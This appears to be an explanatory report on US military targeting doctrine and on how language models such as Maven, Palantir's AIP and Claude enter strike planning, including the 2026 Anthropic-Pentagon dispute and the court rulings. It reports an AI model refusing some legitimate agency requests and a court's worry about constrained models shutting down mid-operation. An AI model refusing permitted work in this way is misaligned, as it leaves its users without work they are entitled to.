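# Where planning support ends and autonomous control begins in dynamic military operations

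## How is an attack planned, and where does software come in?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide the order of attack and the weapons to use, carry out the attacks and check the results. Intelligence analysts, planners, weapons specialists and lawyers can spend months on a set of targets before an aircraft takes off, and commanders approve different parts of that work at different times. Software has long helped with the calculations. Armed forces now also use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help plan strikes, rank targets, revise plans during a mission and choose when to attack.

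It matters in practice whether such uses count as planning aids or as autonomous control over weapons, because governments treat the two differently. States have debated limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for years, while software that only advises has mostly been a side issue in those talks. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, attribute the growing interest in advisory software partly to reports of its use in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

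### The basic terms

A decision support system is software that informs, predicts or recommends, and a person must act on its output before anything happens. It might flag a vehicle in a video, forecast where an enemy unit will move, or propose a target. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage (use a weapon against) targets without further intervention by an operator. This wording follows the US definition, and other governments have their own. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

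A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that produces text, plans or commands to other software. A language model that carries out a multi-step task by calling other programs is called an agent. An agent preparing strike options could search a database of enemy positions, run a program that estimates blast damage, compare the results and draft an order for a commander to sign.

Debates about military autonomy often distinguish a "human in the loop", where the machine waits until a person acts, from a "human on the loop", where the machine carries on unless a person stops it. Neither phrase specifies how much the person knows or how long they have to think. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, mentions aircraft that automatically release decoy flares and radar-confusing chaff as soon as they detect jamming. The crew flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission,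 which approves all such releases in advance rather than each one individually.

### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The fullest public account of how the United States plans attacks is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Commanders follow this doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) restrict online access to current joint publications to holders of a military access card, so there may be a newer edition that the public cannot see. The lessons in the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) still follow the 2018 edition's six phases.

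The joint force commander leads an operation that draws on several armed services. Component commanders for air, land, sea and special operations forces report to the joint force commander. The six phases overlap and repeat, and staffs often work on several at once.

**Objectives and guidance.** The joint force commander, under direction from the President and the Secretary of Defense, sets the operation's objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers which kinds of target come first, what identification is required before an attack, what forces may do to a target, and who else may validate targets or approve the target list. At this point the commander has approved rules and priorities but no particular target.

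**Target development and prioritisation.** Intelligence staff do most of the work in this phase. They begin with whole systems, such as an air defence network or a fuel industry, and look for the parts whose loss would hurt the enemy most. They open an electronic folder for each promising object, which starts as a nomination and joins the candidate target list once its file is fuller. A validation board or similar body checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set when and how forces may fight. Candidates that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if forces may attack them only under certain conditions, such as not using cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list names hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

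Before validation, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a candidate, that is, to check that the object does what the analysts believe it does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and reserve it for cases with a high risk of error, because vetting every candidate would overwhelm the agencies. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answers.

Component commanders and other bodies then nominate targets for a set period, often a single day's flying. The air component's staff normally merges the nominations into one draft ranking, the joint integrated prioritized target list. When the draft holds more targets than the force can attack, as it often does, the staff draw a "cut line" where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The line is only an estimate, so forces may attack a target below it if circumstances change, and they may never attack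 some of the targets above it.

**Capabilities analysis.** Specialists work out which weapon, and how many of them, would produce the intended effect on each target, which is called weaponeering. Planners normally want several weapon options for each aimpoint, ranked by effectiveness. Trained and certified staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm a given weapon would do to civilians and civilian property if used on a given target. The estimate informs the commander's decision, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set by the regional command, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

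**Commander's decision and force assignment.** Planners match aircraft, munitions and sensors to targets and bring the package to the joint force commander. By then, a coordination board of staff officers and component representatives, often chaired by the deputy commander, has usually reviewed the draft target list. The commander can approve the list, reject it, approve it with changes, or delegate the approval. Orders then go out to the units. The ranking still does not fix the order of attack, because refuelling, escorts and timing can all put a lower-ranked target ahead of a higher-ranked one.

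**Mission planning and execution.** The units plan their own sorties in detail and fly them. This is the only phase in which they use weapons. Component commanders can normally change the plan on the day if they stay within the joint force commander's guidance and intent.

In **combat assessment**, analysts judge whether the attack hit, whether the weapon worked as expected and what harm the attack did to civilians, and they decide whether to recommend another attack. Their findings inform the next round of guidance.

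NATO's procedure is similar. Ekelhof describes its six phases from an edition since replaced by NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). The biggest difference is at the start, when the North Atlantic Council, made up of the member states' permanent representatives, must decide that the alliance will intervene at all. The Council then issues approved "target sets", broad classes such as air defences or ballistic missiles, so political leaders begin choosing targets before military staff start work on individual ones. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* covers targeting from the air component commander's perspective. Its terms match those of joint doctrine, as the service has adopted the joint distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes*.

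### When the target will not wait

Deliberate targeting means planning attacks in advance on known targets. Some of these attacks have a fixed time, while others are "on call", with the time left open. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff find, or that change, too late for the planned cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. A dynamic target may be completely unexpected, or it may have been on the target list but not selected for attack until its priority or accessibility changed.

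The same standards of care apply to deliberate and dynamic targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that there may be less intelligence on a dynamic target. There must still be enough to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack. Deciding whether there is enough takes a good deal of judgement and has to be done quickly.

Time-sensitive targets are those so dangerous, or so valuable and fleeting, that the joint force commander will divert aircraft and sensors from other work to attack them. The standard example is a mobile ballistic missile that the enemy is known to have but whose location is unknown. Only the joint force commander can designate a target as time-sensitive, and doing so includes accepting a higher level of risk. The commander might tolerate more danger to civilians to destroy a chemical weapon quickly in a major war, but insist on slower checks in a limited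 operation.

Dynamic attacks follow a sequence of six steps, all of them inside the execution phase.

| Step | Who acts | On what information | What they settle or approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence staff and sensor crews | First detections, priorities from the guidance | Whether the object deserves a closer look |
| Fix | Intelligence staff and sensor crews | Sensors now focused on the object | Its identity, its exact position and the time available |
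| Track | Sensor crews | Continuous observation | That they still have the same object in view |
| Target | Operations staff, with legal and weapons advice; then the holder of engagement authority | Identity, position, restrictions, expected civilian harm, available aircraft | The attack itself, with a chosen weapon and method |
| Engage | The engaging component and its crews | The order, plus any change at the scene | Execution, or a halt if the situation has changed |
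| Assess | Intelligence and operations staff | Imagery and reports after impact | Whether to recommend a second attack |

When something is detected at the find step, staff may recognise it as a target they had already planned to attack, open a new dynamic case, pass it back to the deliberate planners, keep watching it, or drop it and perhaps add it to the no-strike list.

The fix step has to produce positive identification, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as identification drawn from observing and analysing a target's characteristics, whether by eye, from its electronic emissions or through friend-or-foe equipment. This establishes what the object is, but not whether anyone should attack it. That question comes up at the fourth step, called "target", when operations staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the restricted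 lists. They also pick a weapon, estimate collateral damage and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. Then someone with engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, says yes or no. If the sensors lose the object at any point, the staff will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

For a target that has been through deliberate planning, these steps mostly confirm earlier decisions, though they can also lead to a change or cancellation. For a surprise target, all the planning happens during these steps. The steps can also merge. An aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can find, fix, track and attack a target alone, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

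An operation in Afghanistan in September 2003, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff use as an illustration, shows how planned and unplanned attacks overlap. A US-led task force had selected a target in the Sami Ghar mountains, studied its movement patterns and broadcast radio warnings telling civilians to stay away from activity in the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff used imagery to assess the likely collateral damage, an AC-130 gunship identified the target, and the crew received clearance to fire. The attack killed eight enemy personnel. The same evening, a drone detected about 25 fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and the staff used that sighting to plan further attacks.

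Speed against time-sensitive targets comes largely from deciding early. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to do as much coordination and decision-making as they can before the target appears, and to give engagement authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crews. The officer who approves the attack may therefore be applying judgements that someone else made days earlier about that type of target in general.

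### The law, and the lawyer's part

The law of war imposes three duties on forces in every attack. Under the duty of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under proportionality, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the duty of precaution, they must take feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

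An object's status depends on its use at the time of the attack, so it can change from one week to the next. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents take over as a command centre. A week later, the command centre may have moved and local people may have returned. The target list would then include a building used by civilians, even though the entry was correct when the board validated it.

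Proportionality is hard to calculate for a different reason. A collateral damage estimate can quantify the expected civilian harm, but the value of destroying the target that day depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. The two have no common unit, so deciding whether the harm would be "excessive" requires judgement.

In US forces, the legal adviser is a military lawyer called the staff judge advocate. This officer reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces, interprets the rules of engagement, and must be immediately available to give advice during planning and execution. In NATO, a legal adviser also attends the board that presents targets to the commander. The lawyer only advises the commander, who makes the decision.

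### Where the decision gets made

Ekelhof argues that responsibility for the critical decisions is normally spread across the whole targeting process, and thinks it is a mistake to look for a single moment when somebody decides to use force. The argument draws on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. The council or president who approves a class of targets narrows the options, as does the analyst who decides which building in a network matters. The officer who drafts the ranking, the specialist who picks the bomb and the board that reviews the list each shape what the next person sees and limit what that person can sensibly choose.

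On this account, target selection happens mostly during target development, long before anyone launches a weapon. Some practitioners roughly estimate that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work. The figure is not measured, but the target lists and folders support the general picture. Ekelhof concludes that a debate confined to weapons misses much of what matters. Software that selects which images an analyst sees, or which label a vehicle gets, could influence who ends up on an approved target list at least as much as software inside a missile.

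The argument has two limits. First, Ekelhof wrote mainly about deliberate targeting and set aside the distinct problems of dynamic targeting, where fewer people take part, each has less time, and several layers of review can shrink to one officer and one screen. Second, specific approvals can still be identified even when responsibility is spread across many people. In the US procedure, a named person or delegate approves particular targets at two points, when the joint force commander approves the prioritised list and when the holder of engagement authority approves an attack at the fourth step of dynamic targeting. Many people prepare these approvals, but each is given at a definite time by an identifiable person, so one can ask whether any piece of software acts before them, after them or in their place.

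### Where software enters

Armed forces want software in this process chiefly because they collect more data than their people can analyze. Ekelhof reported in 2018 that watching a single drone's video feed took at least three technicians, that analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data, and that they spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. NATO members had also learned in the Balkans, in Libya and in the campaign against Islamic State that a force can easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks.

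Some automation was routine by then. One program estimated how well a given weapon would work against a given target, and another estimated collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class all such targeting automation as "decision support technology" and urge commanders to automate steps of the cycle where possible, while maintaining due diligence in analysis. The label dates from 2018 and covered computer systems, applications and databases that speed up the development and sharing of targeting information. We can't infer from it how the Joint Chiefs would class an agent that drafts orders.

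Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense several countries' doctrines into four phases to show where newer systems fit: setting goals; identifying targets, listing them and choosing the means of attack; executing the mission; and assessing the result. Decision-support software can be used in every phase, though in the first they found it more an aspiration than a reality as of mid-2025, apart from indirect uses such as wargaming. In the second phase, software can nominate and rank targets or suggest a munition. During execution it can help to track a target or compare courses of action, and afterwards it can help to assess damage. An autonomous weapon acts only during execution, when it identifies, selects and engages targets.

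Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also lead to harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the error leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, a person must first believe the output and then act on it. The protection this gives depends on whether the person checks the output, and people often trust machines too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

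This contrast follows partly from the definitions. If an autonomous weapon is defined as something that applies force, it can hardly appear outside the phase where force is applied. The map shows how much of the targeting process falls outside rules written for weapons alone, but because of these definitions it cannot show that autonomy matters only during execution.

Blanchard and Bruun themselves warn that the two categories do not always correspond to two kinds of machine. Their example is the US Patriot air defence missile system, which can be set to either of two modes on the same hardware. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, but an operator must order the engagement. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently of the operator. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers look at the conditions under which a system runs, including what it connects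 to and whose authorisation it needs. This is sound advice for language models, since the same model can summarise reports in one installation and send commands to other software in another.

### A fictional strike cell

A hypothetical strike cell, a small team in an air operations centre, directs attacks over one stretch of territory for one day. Its analysts hold files on 40 candidate objects, including vehicles, radars, buildings and suspected supply dumps. The joint force commander has approved 8 of them as targets. Each approval specifies the target, the permitted weapons, an area, a time window and a limit on expected civilian harm, which together make up the scope of approval. The other 32 objects remain candidates, and nobody may attack them under the existing approvals.

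The cell has 3 aircraft in the air, and the joint force commander has delegated engagement authority to one of its officers. This officer can approve an attack on any of the 8 targets covered by that authority. The officer can approve an attack on a new target, including any of the 32, only after it has gone through the find, fix and track steps and then the legal and collateral damage checks.

Three aircraft cannot attack eight targets at once, so some targets must wait. The order of attack will soon change as a launcher drives off, cloud covers a depot or an aircraft runs low on fuel. The cell's software can read all 40 files, the sensor reports and the state of each aircraft. It can put the targets in order, propose a new plan when something changes and calculate the best minute to attack. The way the cell has set up the software determines how far a plan can proceed before the officer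 has to act.

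## What are language models doing in strike planning now?

US commanders say openly that AI tools speed up strike planning, but they rarely say which tool does which job. Signed statements and court records support a few facts. Much of the other information comes from unnamed officials, outside analysts and the companies that sell the software, so it warrants more caution.

Software in a strike cell might summarise reports, nominate an object as a possible target, rank a list of targets, match weapons to targets, or task a particular aircraft or drone with an attack. A task sent to a drone can start an attack, whereas a summary gives an officer something to read.

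### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring more commercial technology into defence work. Stratton and Kehrt report in the news site The War Horse that thousands of Google employees objected in 2018 to a contract to use the company's AI to analyse and improve drone strikes. Google did not renew the contract. The project continued, and its best-known software today is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds.

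Maven takes in drone footage and other intelligence. Its computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, picks out possible targets for analysts to examine. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that Maven's makers built it for intelligence and targeting. Maven gives staff a shared picture of the intelligence. Its makers did not design it to plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones in real time.

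The language model is a later addition to Maven. The news aggregator daily.dev, summarising press reporting from March 2026, describes a chatbot as a conversational layer on top of Maven's computer vision. The two layers can fail separately. The vision software might mislabel a bus as a military truck, or the language model might rank a correctly labelled truck too high. An officer who reads only the chatbot's answer would struggle to tell which error had occurred.

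In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS describes Maven as effectively the backbone of CJADC2, the Pentagon's long-running effort to link the sensors and forces of all the services. The services still build their own software alongside Maven. The Army, for example, holds a Maven contract but is also paying teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril to prototype a separate command system.

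*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that several years ago the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. The comparison measures labour, not accuracy, and the demonstration came before most military use of language models, so we can learn little about them from it. But it shows how many people can be removed from a process in which, according to Ekelhof, each person's work limits and checks the next person's.

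In April 2025, NATO announced that it too had bought a version of Maven from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

### Chatbots that rank targets

Military staff first used chatbots for work less contentious than strike planning. By April 2025, US forces were using them for intelligence analysis during deployments, according to *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

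The clearest public account of how a chatbot could rank targets appeared on 12 March 2026 in MIT Technology Review's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions*. A US defence official, speaking on condition of anonymity, said staff might give a list of possible targets to a generative AI system that the Pentagon is fielding for classified work. They might then ask it to analyse the information and recommend which targets to strike first. People would check the result.

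The official was describing what the military might do, so the account is weak evidence of what any unit had done by then. It is also unclear whether "possible targets" means objects that a commander has already approved or candidates that nobody has yet validated. In the fictional strike cell, a chatbot that ranks the 8 approved targets affects the order of attack. If it ranks all 40 files, it also affects which of the other 32 objects the staff investigate.

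Companies' demonstrations go further than officials' statements. In 2023, Palantir showed how an operator could use a chatbot in its AIP software against an enemy tank. Once the operator had confirmed that the tank was there, the chatbot offered three courses of action: send a fighter jet, fire long-range artillery, or send infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. The operator passed the options up the chain of command. After the commander chose the infantry, the software produced a battle plan with a route to the tank. The demonstration was staged, so it shows how Palantir wants customers to use the product but not how often the product would get the tank, the route or the choice of weapon wrong in a real war.

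### Iran and Venezuela

Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, made the main official statement about AI in the 2026 war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper wrote on X on 11 March, in a statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Cooper added that humans would also make the final decisions on what not to shoot and when to shoot, and that advanced AI tools could reduce work that used to take hours, or even days, to seconds. Fox News reported this as confirmation that the US military was using such tools in the conflict. Commanders were still making the same case in June, as the title of Schogol (2026), *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, indicates. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

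Cooper's statement is a commitment about who makes the final decision. It doesn't name any software or specify how much of the preparation a machine does or how long the person has to review it.

Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon had used many AI decision support systems in the Iran war, including for strike planning. Earlier software proposed a single kill chain against a target. According to Clark, planners now ask the software which weapons to use against a set of targets and then have it assemble the kill chains. Clark was worried about checks on this process, because members of a conventional planning staff have different expertise and catch one another's mistakes, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system weighed the same factors.

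Clark is an outside analyst and did not name the systems. But if the description is right, software did some of the weaponeering and force assignment in Iran that US doctrine gives to specialists and planning staffs. Those tasks go beyond what CSIS says Maven was built for, so the work may have involved other tools, or Maven's role may have expanded.

The evidence of use in combat operations is stronger for one language model, Anthropic's Claude. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a memorandum of 2 March 2026 by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael complained that during active military operations Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems". He had good reason to play down the military's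 reliance on Claude, which makes his acknowledgement of its operational use more credible.

Claude's role in those systems is less certain. Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) refers to its reported use in planning combat operations against Venezuela and Iran. The Trumpet's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a 'supply-chain risk'*, which repeats other outlets' reports, mentions the operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and says the military was using Claude in Iran for intelligence analysis and "target evaluation". "Target evaluation" could mean anything from summarising a file to recommending a strike.

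Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the ethics of AI, objected to the emphasis on speed. Khlaaf called it "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are, and feared that armed forces could use AI to avoid accountability for mistakes. Whether this criticism is fair depends on the models' error rates, which researchers have begun to measure in tests, and on whether a staff that finishes a plan in seconds uses the time saved to check it or to move on to the next target.

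### Ukraine's Delta

Delta, Ukraine's most important military software, does a different job. It is a battlefield management system that connects the country's drones, which come in around 400 types and are used up at a rate of hundreds of thousands a month. CSIS traces Delta to 2016, when volunteers drew a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers later added tools for keeping drones apart in the air, telling friend from foe, streaming live video with AI analysis, and secure messaging. Delta now draws on reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic warfare equipment, civilians' reports and allied intelligence.

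Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators that Delta puts every drone, sensor and shooting platform on a single network. Delta is orchestration software, which combines sensor data, assigns tasks and tracks many vehicles at once. Maven helps staff work out what is worth attacking, while orchestration software helps them decide which drone goes where.

People still make most of the decisions in Ukraine's strike missions. A typical mission with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. CSIS expects orchestration software to eventually make decisions along the whole kill chain, including which target to strike and which weapon to use. Software can come close to directing weapons without a language model, and CSIS mentions none in Ukraine's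 Delta system.

| System or use | Function | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Nominating possible targets; presenting intelligence | Think-tank analysis (CSIS) and a press summary (daily.dev) |
| Chatbots on deployments, 2025 | Summarising and analysing intelligence | Press report noted by CSET |
| Chatbot for classified work, 2026 | Ranking possible targets | Unnamed defence official, describing a possible use |
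| AI planning tools in the Iran war | Matching weapons to targets; drafting kill chains | Outside analyst; Admiral Cooper confirmed AI use only in general |
| Claude in Iran and Venezuela | Intelligence analysis; "target evaluation" | Pentagon memorandum for operational use; press reports for the functions |
| Palantir's AIP | Proposing forces and weapons; drafting a battle plan | The vendor's own demonstration |
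| Delta | Coordinating and tasking drones | Think-tank analysis (CSIS) |

### Anthropic's two exceptions

A dispute over one supplier's contract made much of this public in early 2026. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

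Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed uses including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out two uses, which Judge Lin's order calls mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every department contract to buy AI services.

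Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He told Michael by email that Claude could not yet do that work dependably and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail, and did not mean to second-guess the Pentagon about running operations. The company also objected on principle, saying that dropping limits it considered essential would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

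Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to a later account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the service without restrictions.

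Amodei publicly refused on 26 February but accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes both directives.

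The Pentagon's reasons concerned control over operations and possible disruption during combat. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Michael's memorandum warned that the company could disable the model or alter its behaviour during combat, and said that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later traced the demand for an approval role to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If they did propose this, it would suit a strike cell badly, because an officer with only minutes to deal with a mobile launcher cannot wait for a software company's answer.

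Joel Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but says it can't embed itself in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March 2026 the company filed two cases, one in the federal trial court in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington.

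In San Francisco, Judge Lin sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* notes, and again on 27 August in a final judgment on most of its claims. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

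On the technical question, Lin relied on evidence from Anthropic that the government had not rebutted. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which does not change by itself. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before use. The complaint in Michael's memorandum rested on a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor about the use of Claude in one operation. Before the government acted, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

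The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after the company refused to allow its products in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

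The two courts' views of the danger are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Lin's findings deal with whether Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. A model could also fail its users without any interference, by refusing requests because of how it was trained. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before deploying a model, though no test covers every situation that arises in war.

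On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, only one of the two designations stands. Both cases depend on procurement law and constitutional rights, so even a final ruling is unlikely to settle which uses of a language model count as autonomous.

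### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business. On 6 March, demonstrators protested against OpenAI's deal on the National Mall in Washington. xAI also agreed to classified military use of its models, according to daily.dev.

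Hegseth's January order is a better guide to these agreements than either side's publicity. If officials follow it, every new contract for AI services will permit any lawful use. A supplier could still train its model to be cautious or add technical safeguards, but the contract would forbid an autonomous use only where US law already does.

### How much does a ban on autonomous weapons cover?

Suppose the fictional strike cell runs its software on a model supplied under Anthropic's terms. The model reads and summarises the 40 files, recommends an order of attack for the 8 approved targets, pairs each target with an aircraft and a bomb, and drafts the orders. The officer then approves the orders one by one. On an ordinary reading, none of this is lethal autonomous warfare, because a person decides on each attack. The limit would clearly apply only if the cell let the model's orders go straight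 to armed drones without the officer's approval.

Many situations between these cases are unclear. The officer might approve a plan at noon and let the model reassign aircraft all afternoon. Whether that breaks the limit depends on what "autonomous" means, and Anthropic and the Pentagon could easily disagree about that, perhaps without ever finding out. Anthropic's limit was purely contractual, and the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would depend on the Pentagon to notice and report a breach.

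In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues that such a limit protects less than it seems to. Villar objects that Anthropic treats a person's authorisation as the main safeguard. Villar separates control, which includes being able to intervene in time, from judgement, which means weighing the facts of a particular case against the law. A civilian who takes part in fighting, for instance, loses protection only while doing so, and someone has to consider what that person is doing at the time. Software that only presents information leaves room for this judgement, but Villar argues that combining data into a finished target recommendation strips out the context, so the officer who approves it has little to judge with. On this view, an advisory system can weaken human judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does.

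Villar's argument is conceptual and does not measure how officers behave. It is also strongest when the officer sees only the recommendation. If the cell's officer can open the target folder, check the imagery and ask a lawyer, they can recover much of the missing context, given enough time. But the criticism does identify an assumption in Anthropic's case, which is that people will catch the model's mistakes in planning. Without that assumption, it would be inconsistent for the company to consider Claude too unreliable to carry out attacks by itself but let the same model help plan them.

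The limit keeps the model out of the one role where its error would lead to an attack with no further human decision. By Anthropic's account, that aim was narrow. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. The terms that Hegseth found unacceptable therefore allowed the planning work reported in Iran and Venezuela. Amodei had confirmed this for the one operation in dispute.

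### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which left little room for such terms. It directs agencies to terminate contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Freedberg reports that it allows narrow waivers for pressing needs, which reportedly cover the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Vendors also need the government's approval to disable models already in use (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute and that there was "no other interpretation".

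A company that objects to autonomous weapons can still refuse to sell to the Pentagon. If it sells, it will need a waiver to keep its own limits. Without a waiver, restrictions on autonomous use have to come from the law and the Pentagon's weapons directive, which the same memorandum orders Hegseth to update.

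## What do United States rules count as an autonomous weapon?

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, including the regional commands that run wars. It is internal policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

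The directive sorts weapon systems by how they come to attack a target. It sets design and testing requirements for all of them, and some also need prior approval from senior officials.

### Three kinds of weapon system

The directive's glossary defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition applies to weapons of any size, lethal or not. Jamming an enemy radar also counts as a use of force.

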